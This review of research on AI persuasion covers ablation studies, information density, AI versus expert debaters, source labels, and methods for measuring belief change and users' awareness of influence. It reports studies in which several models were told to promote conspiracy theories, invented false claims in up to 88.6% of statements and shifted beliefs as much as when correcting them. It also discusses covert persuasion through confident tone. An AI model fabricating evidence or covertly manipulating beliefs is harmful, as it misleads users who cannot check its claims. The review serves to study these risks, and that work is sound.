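An *ablation* removes one ingredient of a treatment to see whether the effect remains. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, used this method to explain their 2024 finding that conversations with an AI can substantially reduce belief in conspiracy theories.

The American participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. A model condensed this into one statement, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. They then talked to an AI that argued against the theory, and rated the statement again. The analysis covered only people whose first rating was 50 or above. Study 1 used GPT-4 and had 1,290 participants, whose average first rating was 81.8. Study 2 used GPT-5.2 and had 903 participants.

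| Study | Version of the conversation | People | Average fall in belief | Difference from baseline (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Baseline: the AI argues with reasons and evidence | 333 | 10.9 | |
| 1 | The AI aims to inform, not persuade | 127 | 11.6 | 0.6 (−3.7 to 4.9) |
| 1 | The AI keeps its replies short | 137 | 13.8 | 2.7 (−1.5 to 6.9) |
| 1 | Participants know that the AI will try to change their minds | 132 | 9.1 | −1.8 (−6.1 to 2.5) |
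| 1 | Participants think of the exchange as a debate | 131 | 11.9 | 0.7 (−3.6 to 4.9) |
| 1 | The rated statement leaves out the participant's own evidence | 164 | 13.3 | 2.3 (−1.6 to 6.1) |
| 1 | Participants rate their belief before describing their evidence | 137 | 10.3 | −0.8 (−4.9 to 3.4) |
| 1 | The AI argues without evidence or reasoning | 129 | 3.8 | −7.2 (−11.4 to −2.8) |
| 2 | Baseline | 336 | 14.6 | |
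| 2 | One tailored message, no conversation | 364 | 11.8 | −2.8 (−5.7 to 0.1) |
| 2 | Conversation about something unrelated | 203 | 1.4 | −13.1 (−16.5 to −9.7) |

The differences in the last column are adjusted for starting belief, so they don't exactly match the gaps between the averages. A negative number means the version worked less well than the baseline.

In Study 1, removing facts was the only change that clearly weakened the effect, reducing it by about two thirds. The AI still told participants that the theory was false and built as much rapport as before. Some of the remaining 3.8-point fall in belief may not be due to persuasion, because belief also fell by 1.4 points in Study 2 among people who chatted about subjects such as cats and dogs. Friendly, fluent disagreement without evidence therefore had a fairly small effect.

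However, the version without facts changed several things at once. The researchers point out that it removed things that usually go together, including specific facts, citations and precise claims. The AI told more stories and drew more analogies instead, and 91% of its first messages appealed to feeling by asking participants to consider the people affected by the events in question. If some believers found this irritating, the condition underestimates what good rhetoric can do.

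Short replies raise a similar problem. They roughly halved the words per conversation, from 1,226 to 588, but reduced factual claims by only a third, from 26.2 to 17.7. The AI also dropped much of the rapport. Length, warmth and the number of facts changed together, and their effects could have offset one another, especially as Yazan and colleagues found that warmth can make an assistant less persuasive.

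#### Effects too small for the study to detect

Each null comparison in Study 1 had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 6 to 7 points, which is more than half of the baseline effect, so it could easily have missed a smaller loss. The results give at least a 97% probability that each version other than the one without facts kept at least half of the effect, but they can't show that any ingredient had no effect.

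This matters for tone because its effects in other experiments are about this small. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, hedged, plain and assertive answers differed from one another by less than six points. Judging by the width of the intervals in the table, a study of this kind would need roughly 1,800 people in each of two conditions to have a good chance of detecting a two-point effect.

Costello and colleagues' design doesn't quite support their claim that a large effect does not require rhetorical ability, meaning the skill of arranging words persuasively around fixed content. None of their conditions kept the claims the same while making the prose clumsier or less assured. Every version came from a fluent model, so we can't tell from the study how a less fluent one would have done with the same evidence.

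In Study 2, one tailored message kept an estimated 79% of the full conversation's effect, though the interval runs from 58% to 101%. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to use matched responses, because if single messages produce most of a conversation's effect, we can learn a good deal about conversations from experiments on single replies. Petrova (2026), in *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion*, reports a similar result for political views, where neither customised messages nor deeper conversations seemed more persuasive than one basic argument.

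#### Evidence from what the AI wrote

The researchers also had GPT-4o score the AI's first messages for 16 persuasion strategies, which they grouped into five categories. Belief fell by 4.9 points more for each standard deviation increase in the score for facts and evidence, and by 3.2 points more for each standard deviation increase in the score for sources and experts. Rapport, stories and appeals to empathy had no reliable association with belief change in this analysis. These figures are weaker evidence than the comparison between conditions, because an AI may present better evidence against theories that are easier to refute.

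Participants who had become less sure mostly said that the AI's facts and logic had persuaded them, but they might have said the same if its polished writing had also swayed them.

In a set of election studies that Lin and others published in 2025, chatbots were also less persuasive when they didn't use evidence, according to Scientific American. Costello and colleagues cite a dramatic loss of persuasiveness in the Canadian and Polish parts of that research.

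### Information density

If facts persuade people, giving them more facts may persuade them more. Kobi Hackenburg and others examined this in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, in which 76,977 people each talked to one of 19 language models about political issues. The researchers measured *information density* as the number of factual claims the model made.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) compares the instructions that researchers randomly assigned to the models, using the average number of claims the model made and participants' average attitudes afterwards for each instruction. Comparing individual conversations would have been misleading, because a curious user may draw out more claims and also be easier to persuade. The most persuasive instruction was to use large quantities of facts and evidence.

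Random assignment rules out differences between users, but it doesn't isolate the effect of fact density. Instructing a model to use many facts can also make its replies longer and more assured, with more figures and names. It can make them less accurate too. The Decoder reports that 62% of GPT-4o's statements were accurate when its instructions emphasised information, compared with 78% under other instructions.

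#### The comparison with expert human persuaders

A later experiment, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), changed the flow of information more directly. It compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the main studies, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in a text chat that usually lasted about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The strongest human group was 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. The AI was still 4.6 points more persuasive than these debaters.

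The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. So in a second study, one version of the AI had to write about as briefly and slowly as a debater. It made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of about 37, and its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points. This made it as persuasive as 43 of the same debaters, who had by then had two four-hour coaching sessions.

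The handicap changed the length of replies, their speed and the number of claims together, so we can't tell which of these changes mattered. The number of claims may well have mattered. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, it accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasiveness, and it was more closely associated with persuasion than the number of words was. The handicap also reduced people's ratings of argument strength and of how much they had learned by about 12 points each, nearly twice as much as it reduced their ratings of feeling understood or enjoying the chat. But speed may also have contributed. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, rapid messages may give people less opportunity to think of objections.

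This result can be reconciled with the conspiracy experiment, in which shorter replies were no less persuasive, if each extra claim adds less than the one before. In the debater study, cutting claims from 37 to 12 reduced persuasion by 4.2 points. If persuasion depends on the logarithm of the number of claims, and the same relationship holds in the conspiracy experiment, then cutting claims from 26.2 to 17.7 should reduce persuasion by about 1.5 points, far too little for that experiment to detect. This calculation is rough because the topics and the methods of counting claims differed.

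Earlier research had found that a model's use of emphatic words explained part of its advantage over people paid to persuade. In this study, the AI used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders, but also fewer hedges, and adjusting for both statistically did not reduce its advantage. Tone therefore probably doesn't explain why AI persuades better than people. A confident tone could still make a given AI answer more persuasive than a hedged one, but only a test that varies the tone can show whether it does.

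### Whether a mass of facts is an argument or a cue

A long list of facts might persuade people because they weigh each one, or because it looks like the work of someone who knows the subject. Hackenburg and colleagues say their data can't distinguish between these explanations. They also suggest a third, that a longer list is more likely to include the one argument a particular person finds convincing.

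In the debater study, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and the share of false claims was almost unrelated to whether people felt that their partner had lied or made things up (r = 0.05). This insensitivity to accuracy might seem to favour the cue explanation.

The conspiracy experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues are more direct, because the researchers randomly assigned the AI to argue for or against a theory. Each of the 3,996 American participants named a theory they were unsure about, and about nine in ten of those theories were false. The first study used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. The second used ordinary GPT-4o, and in the third the researchers told it to use only accurate arguments. The fourth used four newer models, which were allowed to invent evidence. The table shows how far beliefs moved in the direction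 the AI argued for, and how many of its claims were false when it argued for the theory.

| Model | Shift when arguing for the theory | Shift when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
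| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

The fourth newer model, GPT-5.2, usually refused to promote the theory or argued against it. Belief therefore fell by 14 points even when the model was instructed to raise it.

On average, most of the models were about as good at misleading people as at correcting them. Accuracy made some difference to the largest shifts. In the first study, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it.

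Costello and colleagues call this kind of persuasion "truth-blind" from the receiver's side, because people can't check claims during a conversation. But someone can reason carefully from a premise without knowing it is invented, so being unable to check the facts doesn't make them a peripheral cue. People's failure to spot false claims is therefore weak evidence about whether they weighed the argument or responded to a cue.

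Instructing the AI to be accurate cut its ability to promote conspiracy theories by roughly two thirds. Part of this drop came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the AI stopped arguing for the theory, often because the accurate facts led it to argue against the theory instead. In the remaining conversations, its claims were mostly true, but it kept 64% of ordinary GPT-4o's effect. It could still use emphasis framing to support a false conclusion, by stressing suggestive facts and leaving out their context.

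A better test would vary the relevance of the facts while keeping their number the same. One group could read twelve facts that bear on a question, another four of those facts, and a third the same four plus eight that only mention the subject. If those eight facts add to persuasion, readers are responding to quantity, much as uninvolved students agreed more when they heard extra weak arguments. If they don't, quantity alone is probably not the reason. Existing counts can't answer this because they combine relevant facts with ones that only mention the subject. In *Just the Facts*, about 24% of the claims in Study 1 did little to settle whether the theory was true. One such claim in the two studies was that the same hospital treated both Kennedy and Oswald.

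How long beliefs last could also help separate the two effects, since the elaboration likelihood model predicts that beliefs formed through cues fade sooner. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to ten months. The AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. The AI kept at least as large a share of its effect as the humans did, which is mild evidence against the idea that it merely overwhelmed people with quantity. But the remaining effects were too small and uncertain to support a strong conclusion.

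### A target that ignores rhetoric

The designs so far vary what the assistant writes. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) varied the reader instead in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*. They studied whether OpenAI's model o3 can work out what someone knows and wants, then plan what to tell them to change their mind, an ability they call *planning theory of mind*.

The persuader in the game has to get a target to choose a particular one of three policy proposals by revealing some facts and withholding others. In the first experiment, the target was a simple program with assigned values, such as favouring fast development of AI and not caring about public trust. It changed its choice only if new information made another proposal better by those values, so flattery, confidence and eloquence had no effect on it. o3 did very well when it could see what the program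 knew and valued, but no better than chance when it had to find out by asking. Human persuaders did moderately well in both cases.

In the second experiment, people played the target, and in the third they acted on their own views. Here o3 was more persuasive than the human persuaders, although its lead was statistically significant only when it could see the target's knowledge and values. Moore and colleagues conclude that a model can persuade people without planning around what they think, for example through rhetoric.

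This is some of the best evidence that AI can persuade through something other than the right information for the listener, but it doesn't identify tone as the cause. The program answered questions truthfully but never volunteered anything, whereas a person may mention what they care about and so reveal which argument o3 should use. People may also go along with a persuader to be cooperative, a possibility that Moore and colleagues raise. A tester could adapt this method by giving the same messages in two tones to human readers and to a program that tone can't affect. If the program responded identically to both versions, they would contain the same decisive information, and any difference in how people responded to them would come from the tone.

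### One persuader under two labels

The belief that a message comes from an AI is also a cue, and it's easier to isolate than tone because researchers can change the label without changing the text. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes four experiments in which people read a message opposing their view on a policy such as vaccination. Everyone read the same message, but some thought people had written it and others thought an AI had. Those who thought it came from an AI were more receptive to the arguments, more willing to share them and less hostile to the other side.

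*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes research with S. Jung that extended this approach to conversations. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some thought they were talking to a chatbot and others to another participant, but a language model instructed to change their minds wrote all the replies. Those who thought they were talking to a chatbot argued back less and changed their opinions more.

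Tomaino proposes that people see little point in arguing with an AI because they like changing someone's mind and think of an AI's position as fixed. Arguing would strengthen their own view, because they would have to come up with reasons for it. This explanation doesn't depend on trust in the AI. In the transcripts, people who thought their partner was an AI used fewer words such as "but" and gave fewer reasons for their own position.

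Three variations support this account. The AI's advantage shrank when the researchers told people that it could change its mind, and also when they asked people to try to persuade it. Tomaino reports that the advantage disappeared when people received a one-way message. An experiment that compares matched responses as single messages would therefore miss any influence that works by discouraging users from arguing.

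However, the live conversations did not keep the arguments constant. The model replies to what each participant says, so participants who object read different text from those who listen. This could explain part of the difference in persuasion. Researchers could check by having blind raters compare the strength of the model's arguments in the two groups.

The one-way result is also hard to reconcile with the Stanford experiments, in which the AI label made people more receptive even though they also couldn't reply. The topics may explain the difference. A message against someone's political views can make them suspicious of its author's motives, but a message about morning exercise probably doesn't.

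Another experiment, by Boissin and others (2025), found no significant effect of either the label or a human-like conversational tone. In it, 955 people discussed a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief with GPT-4o, which argued against the belief. Some thought they were talking to an AI and others to an "expert", which many took to mean a human, according to PsyPost. The label result is hard to compare with Tomaino's, because calling the partner an expert adds a second cue that could offset any advantage of the AI label.

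Labels also work only if people believe them. According to the Italian research institute FBK, people in a debate experiment with GPT-4 recognised that their opponent was a chatbot about three quarters of the time. If many people in Tomaino's "human" group had guessed that they were talking to an AI, the measured effect of the label would be too small. Researchers can ask participants at the end whom they thought they were talking to, but they shouldn't exclude everyone who guessed correctly. Those people may be more suspicious than the others, and removing them from only one group would create differences that random assignment was supposed to prevent.

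## Measuring belief change that users may misremember

Every method of isolating a cue has to measure how far people's beliefs moved. The simplest way is to ask users whether the assistant changed their minds. To answer, they have to compare their current opinions with their earlier ones, and people tend to remember their earlier opinions as closer to their current ones than they were.

### Experiments on misremembered beliefs

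In 1970, Bem and McConnell showed that people can misremember their earlier opinions after changing them. They used a standard method from research on cognitive dissonance, in which participants gave their opinion on an issue and a week later wrote an essay arguing against that opinion. People who feel that they chose freely to write such an essay usually move towards its position. Bem and McConnell then asked participants what they had thought a week earlier. According to Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the control group remembered accurately, but the people whose opinions had moved said that they had held their new opinions all along.

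Goethals and Reckman's 1973 experiment, described in Jeremy Dean's *Our Secret Attitude Changes*, used a discussion, which is closer to a chat with an assistant. High-school students gave their views on several social issues, including bussing children to school to promote racial integration. A couple of weeks later, supporters and opponents of bussing met in separate groups. In each group, someone working for the researchers argued persuasively for the other side. The students' opinions moved towards that person's position, and those who had supported bussing now remembered having opposed it. The students also said the discussion hadn't significantly changed their views. A control group that had no discussion remembered its earlier views correctly, so ordinary forgetting can't explain the result.

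Wolfe and Williams (2018), in *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*, tested whether the same thing happens when people read. In two experiments, with 128 and 117 students, participants rated their belief that spanking works as discipline on a nine-point scale at the start of the semester. Six to eleven weeks later, they read a text of about 1,900 words that presented evidence for one side. They then rated their belief again and tried to reproduce their first rating. In the table, 1 means complete conviction on the student's original side, 5 means unsure and 9 means complete conviction on the other side.

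| Experiment and text | Recorded earlier belief | Belief after reading | Remembered earlier belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, text opposed the student's view | 2.23 | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| 1, text supported it | 2.06 | 2.48 | 2.48 |
| 2, text opposed the student's view | 2.18 | 3.92 | 3.48 |
| 2, text supported it | 2.33 | 2.65 | 2.75 |

Students who read a text opposing their view moved by about 1.8 points. But they remembered their original view as closer to their new one, so in each experiment they recalled a change of only 0.44 points, about a quarter of the actual change.

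That figure is probably too high. Students who read a text supporting their own side also moved towards the middle, and they remembered having been 0.42 points more moderate than they were. Wolfe and Williams invited only people with fairly extreme first ratings, and such people tend to give milder answers the second time whatever they read. Subtracting the results for supporting texts from those for opposing texts leaves a belief change of about 1.4 points and a memory error of about 0.9, so students failed to remember roughly two thirds of the change. No group read an unrelated text, so we can't tell how much of this came from the opposing text alone.

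Students who remembered the text better were no more accurate about their earlier beliefs. Wolfe and Williams also found that students whose beliefs changed more misremembered their earlier beliefs more. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because they calculated both quantities by subtracting from the same first rating, so any random error in that rating would make the two correlate.

Michael Ross proposed in 1989 that people make these memory errors because they assume their opinions are stable and infer their old opinion from their current one. Another explanation is that the text they have just read dominates what comes to mind. If either is right, a user could sincerely deny that an assistant had changed their mind. Users may also report changes that didn't happen. Wolfe and Williams point to experiments in which people read arguments on both sides of a controversial issue. Participants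 often said that their views had become more extreme, but their ratings before and after reading usually showed no such change.

### Belief shift and belief switch

Researchers who record the earlier belief don't have to rely on memory. Wu and colleagues used such records to calculate two measures in their experiment on confident wording. They subtracted 50 from each 0-to-100 rating, so a positive number means that the person thinks the claim is more likely true than false. Let x₁ be the rating before the assistant's answer and x₂ the rating after it, and let a be 1 if the assistant supports the claim and −1 if it opposes it. Then:

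belief shift = a × (x₂ − x₁)

belief switch = 1 if x₁ × x₂ is negative, and 0 otherwise

Suppose a user is 70% sure that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. The assistant says that it doesn't, and the user ends up at 55%. x₁ is 20, x₂ is 5 and a is −1, so the belief shift is −1 × (5 − 20) = 15 points towards the assistant, but the user hasn't changed sides. A second user goes from 52% to 47%, so x₁ is 2 and x₂ is −3. Their product, −6, is negative, so this counts as a belief switch even though the user moved only 5 points.

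Belief switch is useful when people have to act on one side or the other, but it misses changes in confidence among people who don't switch sides. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, people moved to the assistant's side in 21.0% of trials. In another 28.7% they already agreed with it and became more confident, and in 9.0% they still disagreed but became less confident. Counting only switches would have missed most of the movement towards the assistant. The formula also counts people who start on the assistant's side and leave it, so testers should report the direction of each switch.

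How far a user's belief can shift depends on where it starts. A user who already agrees with the assistant at 90% can move only 10 points further towards it, while one who disagrees just as strongly can move 90. Groups with different starting beliefs will therefore have different average shifts even if the assistant is equally persuasive. Users also misread which side the assistant was on in 9.8% of trials. When Wu and colleagues scored beliefs against the side people thought the assistant had taken, the share who moved away from it fell from 19.3% to 12.2%. Asking users what the assistant said will identify these cases.

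### Choosing what to measure

*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes opinion scales as a common way to measure attitude change. Studies that use these scales differ in several ways that can affect the result.

#### Before and after, or after only

If researchers assign people to versions at random, the groups start out alike on average, so ratings taken afterwards are enough to estimate the effect. Without a rating beforehand, participants also have no earlier answer to defend. But researchers then can't see who changed their mind or check whether people remember their earlier belief correctly, and they need many more participants.

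An earlier rating solves those problems but draws attention to the opinion under study. Some participants will guess the purpose and change their rating to be helpful, or refuse to change it. Others may just repeat their first answer. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025), most people who talked to a chatbot about autonomous vehicles changed their rating by at most one point on a seven-point scale. The paper attributes this to anchoring on the first answer, but the chatbots may simply have been unpersuasive. To test for anchoring, researchers could ask a random half of participants for an earlier rating and see whether the chatbot's effect is smaller in that half.

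Researchers can also disguise the question. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) studied 616 people, most of whom spoke aloud with GPT-4o about feminism. The researchers asked about feminism only once before the conversation, alongside questions on social media and climate change. The control group recorded their own views aloud instead of talking to the AI, which helped separate the AI's influence from the effect of thinking about the subject. Researchers can also take the earlier rating weeks in advance, as in the second experiment with biased writing assistants, although some people won't come back.

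Before-and-after ratings can also mislead because of *regression to the mean*. A rating partly reflects chance, such as a passing mood, and chance is likely to have pushed an extreme rating further from the average. Suppose ratings average 50 and are equally spread out both times, and the first and second ratings have a correlation of 0.8. People who first answered 90 will then average 50 + 0.8 × 40 = 82 the second time, a fall of eight points without any persuasion.

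Costello and colleagues left out people who rated their belief in their conspiracy theory below 50, so some of the fall in belief could have come from regression to the mean. But belief hardly fell in the control group, which talked about something unrelated. Of the people who started above 50, 1.5% in the control group ended below it, compared with 23.1% of those who had the full debunking conversation. A comparison of two tones doesn't need a separate control for regression if researchers select people the same way for both, because regression should affect both groups equally.

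#### A visible or hidden earlier rating

Wu and colleagues showed participants their first rating on the slider while they gave the second. This prevents accidental changes, such as choosing 68 after forgetting an earlier choice of 70. But it also makes any change deliberate, and researchers can no longer test whether people remember their earlier view.

It's hard to predict whether people will change their attitudes more or less when they can see their first rating. Greenwald (1975) sets out opposite predictions from two theories of why people change their attitudes to fit what they have done. Dissonance theory predicts more change when people are reminded of their first attitude, because its conflict with their behaviour is more obvious. Self-perception theory predicts less, because people infer their attitude from their behaviour only when they have little else to go on. Hiding the first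 rating is better for studying covert influence, since users of an assistant don't normally have a record of what they used to think.

#### One question or several

A single question is quick, easy to hide among others and closely tied to the claim the assistant discussed, but its answers are noisy. Averaging answers to several questions reduces the noise. However, asking five questions about vaccines, for example, makes it obvious that the study is about vaccines, and some of the questions may cover points the assistant never mentioned, which would make the measured effect smaller.

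The size of the steps on the scale also matters. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) used a slider with six positions, from 0 to 100 in steps of 20, to make people take a side. On that scale, an average effect of two points requires about one person in ten to move a whole step. A finer scale can record smaller changes in each person.

#### Stated attitudes or real choices

People's behaviour can change without a matching change in what they report. Nisbett and Wilson describe a 1967 experiment by Valins and Ray in which people with a fear of snakes heard what they thought was their own heartbeat. It sped up when they saw a warning of an electric shock but stayed steady when they saw pictures of snakes. They later approached a live boa constrictor more closely than people who knew that the sounds were not their heartbeat, but they didn't report being less afraid. In most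 of the studies Nisbett and Wilson reviewed in this area that measured both behaviour and self-reports, the self-reports showed no significant effect. These studies may exaggerate the difference between the two measures, because journals could have been more likely to publish studies whose main result, a change in behaviour, was positive.

The reverse also happened in Yazan and colleagues' experiment, where the warm assistant affected people's stated confidence in the experts but had no detectable effect on their decision about the flood budget. Real choices, such as where to donate a bonus, show whether an influence changes what people do, and they give people a reason to answer honestly. But a choice also depends on money, habit and taste, so a belief can change without affecting it.

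#### Immediately or later

An immediate rating usually measures the effect at its largest, and a later one measures how much of it lasts. In Hackenburg and colleagues' debate study, most of the AI's effect faded within months. A delay also makes it less obvious that the question is related to the conversation, but it gives people time to encounter other arguments.

Some participants will also drop out. About 78% of participants in the first of Costello and colleagues' 2024 experiments completed a follow-up roughly 12 days later. At that rate, a tester who needs 392 people at the end should start with about 500. Dropout is most harmful when it differs between groups. Even within a single session of the later study, 5.1% of people assigned to the full conversation left before the final rating, compared with 0.8% of those who received one message. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis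 assuming that nobody who left had changed their mind, and the full conversation still reduced belief by 12.5 points more than the unrelated chat.

### How many people a test needs

Suppose a tester compares two tones and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, using a two-sided test at the 5% level. With equal groups, the number of people needed for each version is approximately:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

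Here d is the effect in standard deviations (SD), 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, and 0.84 comes from the 80% chance of detection. Detecting an effect of 0.2 SD requires 15.7/0.04, or about 392 people per version. Detecting an effect of 0.034 SD, a figure from research on ordinary use of assistants, requires about 13,600 per version. If ratings on a 100-point scale have an SD of 20, this smaller effect is about 0.7 points.

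Adjusting statistically for an earlier rating reduces these numbers because that rating explains much of the variation between people. If its correlation with the final rating is r, the adjustment multiplies the required number by 1 − r². With r = 0.8, the multiplier is 0.36, so 13,600 becomes about 4,900.

| Correlation between earlier and final rating | People per version for 0.2 SD | People per version for 0.034 SD |
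|---|---|---|
| No earlier rating | 392 | 13,600 |
| 0.5 | 294 | 10,200 |
| 0.8 | 141 | 4,900 |
| 0.9 | 75 | 2,600 |

Adjusting for the first rating is more efficient than subtracting it from the second. If both ratings have equal spread and their correlation is r, subtraction multiplies the number of people needed by 2(1 − r). That means about 5,400 people when r is 0.8, and no reduction when r is 0.5.

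An earlier rating is worth collecting even if it makes people somewhat less willing to change their answer later. If the earlier and later ratings have a correlation of 0.8, this anchoring would have to shrink the effect by 40% before an after-only design of the same size had a better chance of detecting it. Anchoring would still make the estimated effect too small, so it matters more to testers who want to measure the effect's size than to those who only want to know whether it exists.

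The number of people a test needs also depends on the outcome it measures. Suppose 60% of the variation in answers to one question reflects real differences between people and the rest is noise. Averaging four such questions would raise that share to about 86%. Without an earlier rating, detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations of the real differences would then take about 460 people per version instead of 650. A test that measures a choice between two options can need far more people. If a confident tone raises the share of people who choose the recommended option from 50% to 52%, the tester needs about 9,800 people per version to detect it.

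All of these figures treat the effect as the same for every topic. If it varies, the tester also needs more topics.

### Recollection error as a measure

A faulty memory ruins the question "Did you change your mind?", but it can be worth measuring for its own sake. *Recollection error* is the gap between the earlier belief that researchers recorded and the one the person remembers. If x₃ is the remembered rating, centred like the others, the error in the assistant's direction is:

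recollection error = a × (x₃ − x₁)

Belief shift is the sum of this error and the change the person remembers, a × (x₂ − x₃). In the knuckle example, the user went from 70% to 55%. If they remember starting at 60%, they are aware of 5 points of change, and the other 10 are recollection error.

A single person's error in recalling an earlier rating doesn't mean much, because people often misremember their ratings anyway. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, participants recalled their own rating exactly in only 45.8% of the trials in which nobody had tampered with it. Testers should therefore compare the average error with that of a control group that waited equally long. If the wait is only five minutes, people may remember that they clicked on 70 even if they no longer recall being so sure, which would hide the error. If it is several weeks, ordinary forgetting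 adds noise.

A user may misremember an earlier belief even if the assistant did nothing wrong. In research on *hindsight bias*, people estimate a quantity, learn the correct figure and then try to recall their estimate. *Memory load of information encoded amplifies the magnitude of hindsight bias* gives the example of someone who guesses that talking uses 30 muscles and then learns that it uses 72. Their memory of the guess will tend to drift towards 72. An accurate, plainly worded answer from an assistant could have the same effect.

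Matched responses can show how much a cue adds. Suppose beliefs move 5 points after a plain answer and 9 after a confident one, but both groups remember moving 3 points. The confident wording added 4 points of belief change, and people remember none of that addition. The order of the questions may not matter much, since Wolfe and Williams report that asking for the remembered belief before the current one made no difference in a later experiment.

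This result would be good evidence that people were unaware of the extra change, but not that they failed to notice the confident tone or the assistant's intent.

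## Testing whether users noticed the influence

People who misremember how far their beliefs moved may still have noticed that the assistant sounded very sure, or suspected that it was trying to sell them something. A tester has to ask them to find out, but people are often wrong about what influenced them, and their answers depend on how and when the tester asks.

### Why people misreport what influenced them

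In a mock consumer survey, Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right nearly four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewers asked directly whether position might have affected their choice, almost everyone said no.

In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then did a word-association task. Students who had learned "ocean–moon", for example, had to name a detergent, and the researchers expected them to say "Tide" more often. On average, the pairs raised the share of students who gave the expected answer from 10% to 20%. Almost nobody mentioned the pairs when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it. When the researchers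 asked about the pairs directly, about a third said that the pairs had probably had an effect.

That third may not have noticed anything either. For each of eight target words, Nisbett and Wilson divided the number of students who reported an influence by the estimated number the pairs had influenced. The ratios ranged from 0 to 244%, so for at least one word, more than twice as many students reported an influence as were estimated to have been influenced.

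Nisbett and Wilson think that people explain their judgements by asking themselves what would plausibly cause such a judgement, and that they are right when the real cause is obvious. They cite a 1931 experiment by Maier, in which people had to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to hold at once. After Maier casually set one cord swinging, people typically worked out within 45 seconds how to use it as a pendulum. Some had earlier seen him twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he knew was useless, and all of them credited that hint and denied that the swinging cord had helped. Likewise, when users explain why they believe an assistant, they will probably name its evidence, because most people think evidence is what ought to persuade them.

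These studies don't show how often people are wrong in general about what influenced them, because Nisbett and Wilson looked for situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They admit this, and add that their own predictions about what would influence people were no more accurate than the participants' reports.

### What an awareness check needs

In *Unconscious influences on decision making*, Newell and Shanks argue that many apparent cases of unconscious influence come from poor questions about awareness. They set out four criteria for an awareness check, which the table applies to an assistant.

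| Criterion | What it requires | A check that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Pressures that have no effect on the belief, such as a wish to look independent, should not affect the answer | "Did you let a chatbot sway you?" |
| Relevance | The question covers the information that the person actually used | "Was the assistant politically biased?", when the cue was a confident tone |
| Immediacy | The question comes during the task or as soon afterwards as possible | A question at the end of a long survey |
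| Sensitivity | The person has the same reminders as when the influence occurred | A question about wording once the answer has left the screen |

Newell and Shanks think the stocking study fails on relevance. People looked at the stockings from left to right, and may have preferred each new pair as long as it seemed no worse than the last. Because the pairs were identical, this rule would lead them to choose the one on the far right. If so, position affected only the order in which people looked, and they were telling the truth when they said they had judged quality. Newell and Shanks compare them with someone who views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one, but is not unconsciously influenced by the day of the week.

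The same argument applies to tone. Suppose confident wording makes a study sound stronger, and a user believes a claim because the study sounded strong. If a tester asks whether the tone was persuasive, the user can honestly say no. Newell and Shanks would not call this an unconscious influence, but it is still covert, because the user doesn't know that a plainer answer would have convinced them less. A shop could sell more of its most expensive stockings by moving them to the right, whichever account of the shoppers' thinking is correct. A tester should therefore also ask people what they would have believed after reading the other version.

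Newell and Shanks reviewed several areas of research on decisions and found little convincing evidence of unconscious influence. They also cite later studies in which people explained their own judgements better than observers could, so self-reports have some value. In a commentary on the review, Sher and Winkielman (2014) agree that studies of unconscious influence are only as compelling as their measures of awareness. A poor measure will miss awareness that people had, which makes it easier to conclude that they were influenced unconsciously.

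### From open questions to a forced choice

*Funnel debriefing* starts with an open question and asks narrower ones as it goes on. The order matters because each question reveals more about the purpose of the study. A tester who has used matched responses to compare a confident tone with a plain one could proceed like this:

1. Record the participant's belief in the claim, so that the later questions can't affect it.
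2. Ask what led them to that rating. Raters who don't know which version the participant read then count the answers that mention the wording.
3. Ask whether anything about the way the answer was written affected them.
4. Ask how sure the assistant sounded.
5. Show the answer they read next to its matched version, in random order, and ask which one they saw.
6. With both versions still on the screen, ask how they would have rated the claim after reading the other one.

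The open question will usually give the lowest estimate of awareness, because people leave out things they noticed but thought unimportant. The narrower questions give higher estimates, partly by reminding people of what they noticed and partly by suggesting an answer. In the word-pair experiment, the share of people reporting an influence rose from almost none to about a third.

People can't score well on the forced choice in step 5 just by being suspicious. Someone who remembers nothing about the tone will be right half the time. But the forced choice tests memory for the wording, so a good score shows only that the cue registered. People may recognise the confident version immediately without realising that it affected them.

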